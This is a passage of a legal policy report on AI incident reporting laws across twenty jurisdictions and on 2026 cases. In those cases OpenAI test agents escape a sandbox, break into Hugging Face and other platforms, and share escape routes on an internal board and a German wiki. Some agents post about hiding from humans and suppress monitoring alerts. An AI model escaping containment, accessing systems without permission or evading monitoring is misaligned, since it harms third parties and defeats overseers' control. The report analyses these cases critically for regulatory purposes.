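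Some harms are ongoing and can't be counted as separate incidents. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 people a week used ChatGPT while showing signs of serious mental health problems. If this counted as a reportable event, OpenAI would have to report it every week. Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies instead measure the usual rate of such harms and report an abnormal rise, much as banks monitor losses from fraud. Companies would first have to agree on what to measure, and a high but steady rate would still go unreported unless regulators also set a maximum.

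The study is small, and the researchers chose cases to cover particular kinds of risk, so it does not show what share of all AI incidents the laws miss. Its strongest evidence is the wording of the laws, which anyone can check.

### Twenty jurisdictions, and China

In Schwab and colleagues' study of twenty jurisdictions, five researchers searched official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026 and made a record for each relevant section of a law, guideline or bill. They recorded a "confirmed absence" only after searching all the official sources they had identified and finding nothing. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

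Alongside the 27 provisions on reporting, the researchers recorded 78 confirmed absences. That count overstates how many countries lack reporting duties, because one country can account for several absences. Eight jurisdictions have no duty at all: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have only the duties that come from EU law. The other ten have at least one provision of their own, though many of these provisions are voluntary or not yet in force.

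The study also covers only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, so "absence" here means that no rule requires a report about the AI as such. A Canadian company whose chatbot leaked customers' conversations might still have to report the leak under Canada's privacy law.

South Korea's AI law of 2025 and its accompanying decree place binding duties on developers, but neither creates a channel for incident reports. The only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector. Under these, a financial company should immediately tell its supervisor about an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system, even if the incident has not happened yet. This trigger is earlier than almost any in the EU, but the guidelines would not apply if, for example, a hospital's AI system harmed patients.

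The table gives some of the other duties outside the EU.

| Country | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Financial companies | AI incidents that could threaten the financial system | Immediately | No |
| Brazil | Courts | Harmful events involving generative AI in the courts | 72 hours | Yes |
| India | Online intermediaries | Material involving crimes that other laws require them to report | None | Yes |
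| Israel | Financial firms | Suspicions of money laundering involving generative AI or deepfakes | None specific to AI | Guidance |

Most of these duties use channels built for other purposes, which helps because the regulator already knows the companies and has powers over them. Israel's money-laundering authority also changed its instructions to name generative AI, so that it can find AI cases among its other reports. But none of the four duties would clearly apply if a laboratory's model made hiring tools reject everyone over fifty. In the twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found binding duties on providers of general-purpose models only in EU law.

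They left out the United States and China because the companies that build the most capable models are there. China has reporting duties, but they focus on security and illegal content. National rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other network operators to do so within four. These rules also cover faults in software and hardware, so a Chinese electricity company might have to report an outage caused by its own AI agent. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers that discover illegal content to stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Neither set of rules would clearly cover the hiring tool.

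### Where a shared form would help

In the EU, duplication is a large part of the problem. Six of the eleven reports in the Portuguese example were duplicates, and a common form would make those quicker to write even if the companies still had to send all of them. In most of the other jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, the larger problem is the lack of binding duties, which a better form does not fix.

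The comparison somewhat favours the EU, because Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the AI Act. More duties on paper also do not necessarily mean that regulators receive more useful reports. The study did not examine whether companies file the required reports or whether anyone acts on them.

Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a common form now, because aligning their systems later would be costly. The argument is most convincing for countries that have not yet written a reporting duty. In the summer of 2026, South Korea was consulting on a new rule that might require developers of the most powerful models to report incidents. It could use the OECD's fields without replacing an existing AI form. It would still have to decide which events developers must report, how quickly, and whether the duty applies before anyone is hurt.

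## The incidents of 2026: which reports were owed and which were made

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the European Commission and the public less than two weeks after the break-in began. Authorities in Brussels and several American states have since asked OpenAI for more information, and California has sued it. Yet lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act or California's SB 53 required OpenAI to report the incident.

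### Who learned about the July incident, and when

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) describe an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards and confined the models to a test environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test, apparently without anyone telling them to.

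Hugging Face traced the activity to 9–13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. It stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 16 July it published a notice saying it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had caused the breach.

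The Commission confirmed on 23 July that it had received a notification from OpenAI, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* reports that Commission officials added a week later that OpenAI had told them before the matter became public. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI also said it had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities, but does not name them.

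| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | To whom | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | Law enforcement | Which agency, and the exact date |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Public | Nothing about the date; the culprit was unknown at the time |
| Probably by 21 July | OpenAI | European Commission, including its AI Office | Exact date, content and legal basis |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Public | Many details, some of which OpenAI published on 26 August |
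| Unknown | OpenAI | Law enforcement and other authorities | Which ones, and when |
| Unknown | OpenAI | Cal OES, which receives SB 53 reports | Whether OpenAI reported at all |
| By 16 November | OpenAI | California's attorney general | When OpenAI first made contact |
| Unknown | Hugging Face | European data protection or cybersecurity authorities | Whether Hugging Face reported at all |

The row for Cal OES may stay blank, because reports under SB 53 are confidential and the agency's yearly summaries are anonymised.

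### The dispute over the AI Act

OpenAI owed the AI Office a report only if the AI Act applied to the test and the break-in was a serious incident. Both points are in dispute.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the German think tank Centre for European Policy, concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules. The reporting duty in Article 55 covers models on the market, and this was an internal test of an unreleased model. Küsters calls this gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

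However, one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market in Europe. *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, a commentary from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, argues that OpenAI therefore had to report serious incidents involving it. This argument became somewhat weaker in August, when OpenAI published an account that attributed the breach primarily to an internal research model. But the Act has no exception for incidents in which a released model played only a minor part.

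The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes a test meant to be contained. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's real systems, although OpenAI never meant to test them there.

According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This result is sensible, since a break-in harms a company just as much whether or not the model was for sale. It is harder to derive from the Act's text, because Article 2(8) exempts an activity and has no clause that ends the exemption when the activity goes wrong. The Act's preamble offers some support for the official's view, because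 it refers to serious incidents that result from a model's development as well as its use.

The second question is whether the break-in caused a kind of harm that has to be reported. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, note that it arguably did not. It did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously damage property. If the intruders had copied personal data, there would have been a stronger case that OpenAI had to report an infringement of fundamental rights.

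The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models strengthens the case for a report. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI has signed all of it, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Fischer and Presta add that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though the guidance isn't binding. If OpenAI first suspected its own models when it read Hugging Face's notice on 16 July, its deadline was 21 July, which it appears to have met. If its engineers suspected the models earlier, the report may have been late.

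Herbosch (2026), writing with Hannes Bastians in the legal publication Lawfare, disagrees with Küsters and concludes that the incident was reportable. But in their article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, whose full title ends with "If We're Lucky", they warn that future incidents may not be. Both sides therefore expect the Act to miss some escapes. They disagree about whether OpenAI was required to tell the AI Office about this incident or did so voluntarily.

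OpenAI's notification does not settle that question, because a cautious company can report without accepting that it had to. The notification has not satisfied the AI Office either. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews' reporting, describes the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied as voluntary disclosures and says the AI Office judged them insufficient.

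### What OpenAI owed in the United States

SB 53 covers frontier models that a company uses only internally, so the dispute in California is about the four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena rule out the three that require actual harm. They break the fourth, a model's use of deception against its developer, into three elements.

The first element is deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The models bypassed restrictions and looked for stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, could not tell from public accounts whether the models had tried to hide their actions. Küsters' later account of a presentation by OpenAI staff suggests that concealment was not the main problem. Parts of the models' written reasoning seemed to recognise that their actions were illegitimate,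 but the models produced far too much reasoning for anyone to notice those parts in time.

The second element is that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the two lawyers, Arnold and Llerena, think this element is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, not to see whether the models would deceive it or attack a real company. Their reading is closer to the law's wording, which excludes only tests designed to elicit "this behavior".

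They think the third element, a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy, because the incident caused little financial harm and no injuries. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the legal test is what the incident shows about future risk. The law's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the models did both on a small scale. Still, a company's lawyers could honestly conclude that breaking into one website reveals little about the chance of a catastrophe.

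More broadly, Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot know whether all three elements are present until it has investigated. They argue that reporting should help uncover this information, not require it first. In July, for example, Cal OES could have asked OpenAI whether the models had hidden their actions, but only if someone had first told the agency about the incident.

According to Fischer and Presta, no federal law clearly required a report. CIRCIA, the rule for critical infrastructure, had not taken effect. The SEC's disclosure rule covers listed companies, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face appears to have been listed at the time. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027 and use California's definition, so a similar incident after that would be reportable either in all three states or in none.

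OpenAI also had an earlier warning that no law clearly required it to report. According to Küsters, copies of its models had been using an internal software service as a shared message board to exchange ways out of their test environments. OpenAI noticed after roughly two months, because the extra traffic had helped cause an outage. It cleared the board and closed the flaws, but a model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days, and the sharing eventually led to Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, a regulator might have learned of the problem before it harmed another company.

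### What Hugging Face owed as the victim

Hugging Face did not provide the models, so it owed no report under the AI Act or SB 53. Any duty to report would have come from older laws and depended on what the intruders had accessed.

IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reports that the intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. According to IBTimes UK, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests. Under the GDPR, Hugging Face would have to report this only if the material included personal data and the leak was likely to put people at risk. Credentials that one program uses to log in to another usually don't identify anyone. But on the first day, an investigator can't rule out that an intruder has used them to open a database of users.

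The 72-hour limit would have forced Hugging Face to decide with little information. If it became aware of a personal data breach on 13 July, the last day of the activity, its report was due on 16 July. OpenAI did not publicly explain where the attack came from until five days later. Hugging Face would have reported an unknown attacker to a European authority, while the explanation went from OpenAI to the AI Office.

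If Hugging Face counts as a cloud provider and the intrusion was serious enough, NIS2 might have required an even faster warning, in which the company stated whether it suspected a crime. On 16 July it had good reason to suspect one. By 21 July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, was saying he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record. Hugging Face would then have had to correct its first account at a later stage of reporting.

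The table covers only the July incident.

| Law | Did OpenAI have to report? | Did Hugging Face have to report? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Disputed | No |
| GDPR | Probably not, since the data came from another company | Only if personal data leaked and people were at risk |
| NIS2 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No, the duty started in September | No, the duty started in September |
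| SB 53 | Unclear | No |
| New York and Illinois AI laws | No, not yet in force | No |
| American state breach laws | Probably not | Only if listed personal data leaked |
| CIRCIA | No, not yet in force | No, not yet in force |

Other victims may also have had a duty to report. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, mentions four more platforms that the models breached. Five companies could therefore have filed breach reports because of one test, but none of these companies could have explained how the models escaped.

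### The German wiki

Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, an old German website for programmers, to save results, exchange answers and leave hints for later agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. They also found that some agents had tried to get around their restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site.

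OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, after the researchers had made it public. TNW, citing Reuters, reports that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks. On 7 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed when asked that the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI. He would not say when it had arrived, and neither he nor OpenAI has explained which legal duty it was meant to satisfy.

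It is unclear whether the report was about the wiki. TNW took Regnier to mean that it was, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident and not the wiki. The words ABC Color quotes fit either account because Regnier didn't name the reported incident.

Any report OpenAI sent about the wiki in September could have missed even the 15-day limit in the code of practice, because the company's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks. But TNW doubts that any of the code's limits applied, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. The market-release problem could also arise again, since neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the agents ran on a released model.

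The wiki incident may come closer than the Hugging Face incident to meeting one part of SB 53's trigger, deception against the developer. Some of the agents' posts were about how to hide from humans, according to the Bulgarian news report *ИИ агенти отвлякоха германска страница, скриха се от хората* from Dnes.bg. If the agents were hiding from OpenAI's own monitoring, that would look much like such deception. OpenAI could reply that agents sharing answers on a programmers' website do not show a higher risk of catastrophe. The website's operator probably owed no report, because no personal data is known to have leaked and a hobby site is not an essential service.

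### Incidents that others had to find

The next case, like the wiki case, depended on independent researchers, who published evidence on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software library, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for security flaws to exploit.

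Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. That reading would be defensible, because the Act's definition requires harm. It would also mean that the AI Office mostly hears about incidents that are already hard to hide.

Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a portal for Medicare statistics, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Laws such as NIS2 address this problem by requiring a short warning first and an explanation later. A named recipient would also have helped, because an urgent email is easily missed in a general inbox.

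After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. It told the Commission before it told the public. The reporting duties did not clearly require such a search. A company that never reviewed its old tests would have had nothing to report, which puts companies that do review them at somewhat of a disadvantage.

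Outside laboratories run some tests of AI models. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. In such a case the laboratory has the logs, but the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to report the incident.

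### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The lawsuit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to access other organisations' systems without permission.

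The second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its value to society. Neither claim concerns a failure to file an SB 53 report, even though Bonta enforces that duty. He may think the July incident did not meet the law's definition of a reportable incident, or that a claim about unsafe testing gives him more power to change what OpenAI does.

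The most important allegation for incident reporting is Bonta's claim that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told his investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 successful attacks. The difference also doesn't show that OpenAI broke a reporting law about 50 times, because a loss of control that injures nobody usually isn't reportable in California. If the numbers are right, the state learned more by investigating OpenAI than its reporting law had required the company to tell it.

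Bonta also cites an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent allegedly escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. Even if these allegations are true, OpenAI would probably have owed no report, because nothing suggests that the agent hurt anyone.

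Another of Bonta's points is closer to SB 53. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that did this deceptively in ordinary work would meet most of the definition in the law's fourth category. Whether OpenAI also had to tell Cal OES would depend on what the agents actually did and how much risk their actions showed.

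California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum under SB 53 for hiding a single reportable incident. The total could be far higher if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people a statement misled.

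OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he also promised to keep sharing information with Bonta's office. The incidents at Anthropic and Google give some support to his point about singling out one company, but that point does not answer the allegation that OpenAI's statements were misleading. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

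### Several inquiries into one event

Bonta's office had been asking questions long before it sued. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, quotes him as saying in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". The office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October.

In August Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded explanations from OpenAI. Alabama has also opened an investigation, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* refers to an experimental model that OpenAI "released" in July, although OpenAI has described the main model as internal. That difference could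 determine whether the AI Act applies.

The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the requests public on 14 October. Hardwareluxx notes that nobody has said whether they are simple requests or formal decisions, which the AI Act treats differently. The AI Office has not announced that either company broke the Act. According to ABC Color, the office had already sent separate requests to more than 30 AI providers by 1 September.

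A regulator can request information without first showing that a serious incident occurred, which makes a request more useful in one way than a reporting duty. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving incomplete information, according to TNW. But a regulator can ask only about events it has heard of, and the AI Office could ask about RubyGems only because volunteers had found the evidence.

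Inquiries can duplicate one another, as reports do. Arnold and Llerena list questions that any authority would want answered, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how OpenAI detected the breach and how soon it told the victims. California, Alabama, the coalition and the AI Office can each ask all of these questions in different words. There is no common form, and no rule that an answer to one authority satisfies the others.

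### Proposed changes

In August OpenAI proposed an amendment to SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it would require companies to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This fits the Hugging Face incident well but not the German wiki incident, because the wiki was public. The wording Engadget quotes would require companies to monitor for such incidents but not to report them.

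Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong, but by September he was calling its failure to cover the hack a mistake, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). That month, Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to negotiate a safety agreement among themselves, with independent checks, saying AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). California passed new AI laws in September, two of which create a framework for independent audits, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. But the definition of a critical safety incident was still narrow at the end of November, according to Fischer and Presta.

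Arnold and Llerena would widen that definition so that companies also report stolen models and losses of control, even if nobody is hurt, and unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. Both the Hugging Face and wiki incidents would probably qualify. To limit the extra work, companies could send a simple notice first, or cover less urgent events in periodic reports. An agency would be able to adjust the list as it learned which events matter, and would need to, because "unexpected" could otherwise cover much of what ordinarily happens in an AI laboratory.

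They also want authorities to share what they receive. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. With such an agreement, the AI Office could have shown an American agency what OpenAI had told it in July. This would let a second government learn from a report the company had already written, without creating a duty to report.

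For the EU, Küsters wants the Commission to explain how companies should report serious incidents that occur in tests before release, either in the code of practice or in guidance on Article 55. Either could settle how the Commission reads the exemption, though a court could still disagree. Only an amendment could remove the exemption. He also points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft. An AI investigator with the same remit could have examined the July incident without first deciding whether the model was on the market.
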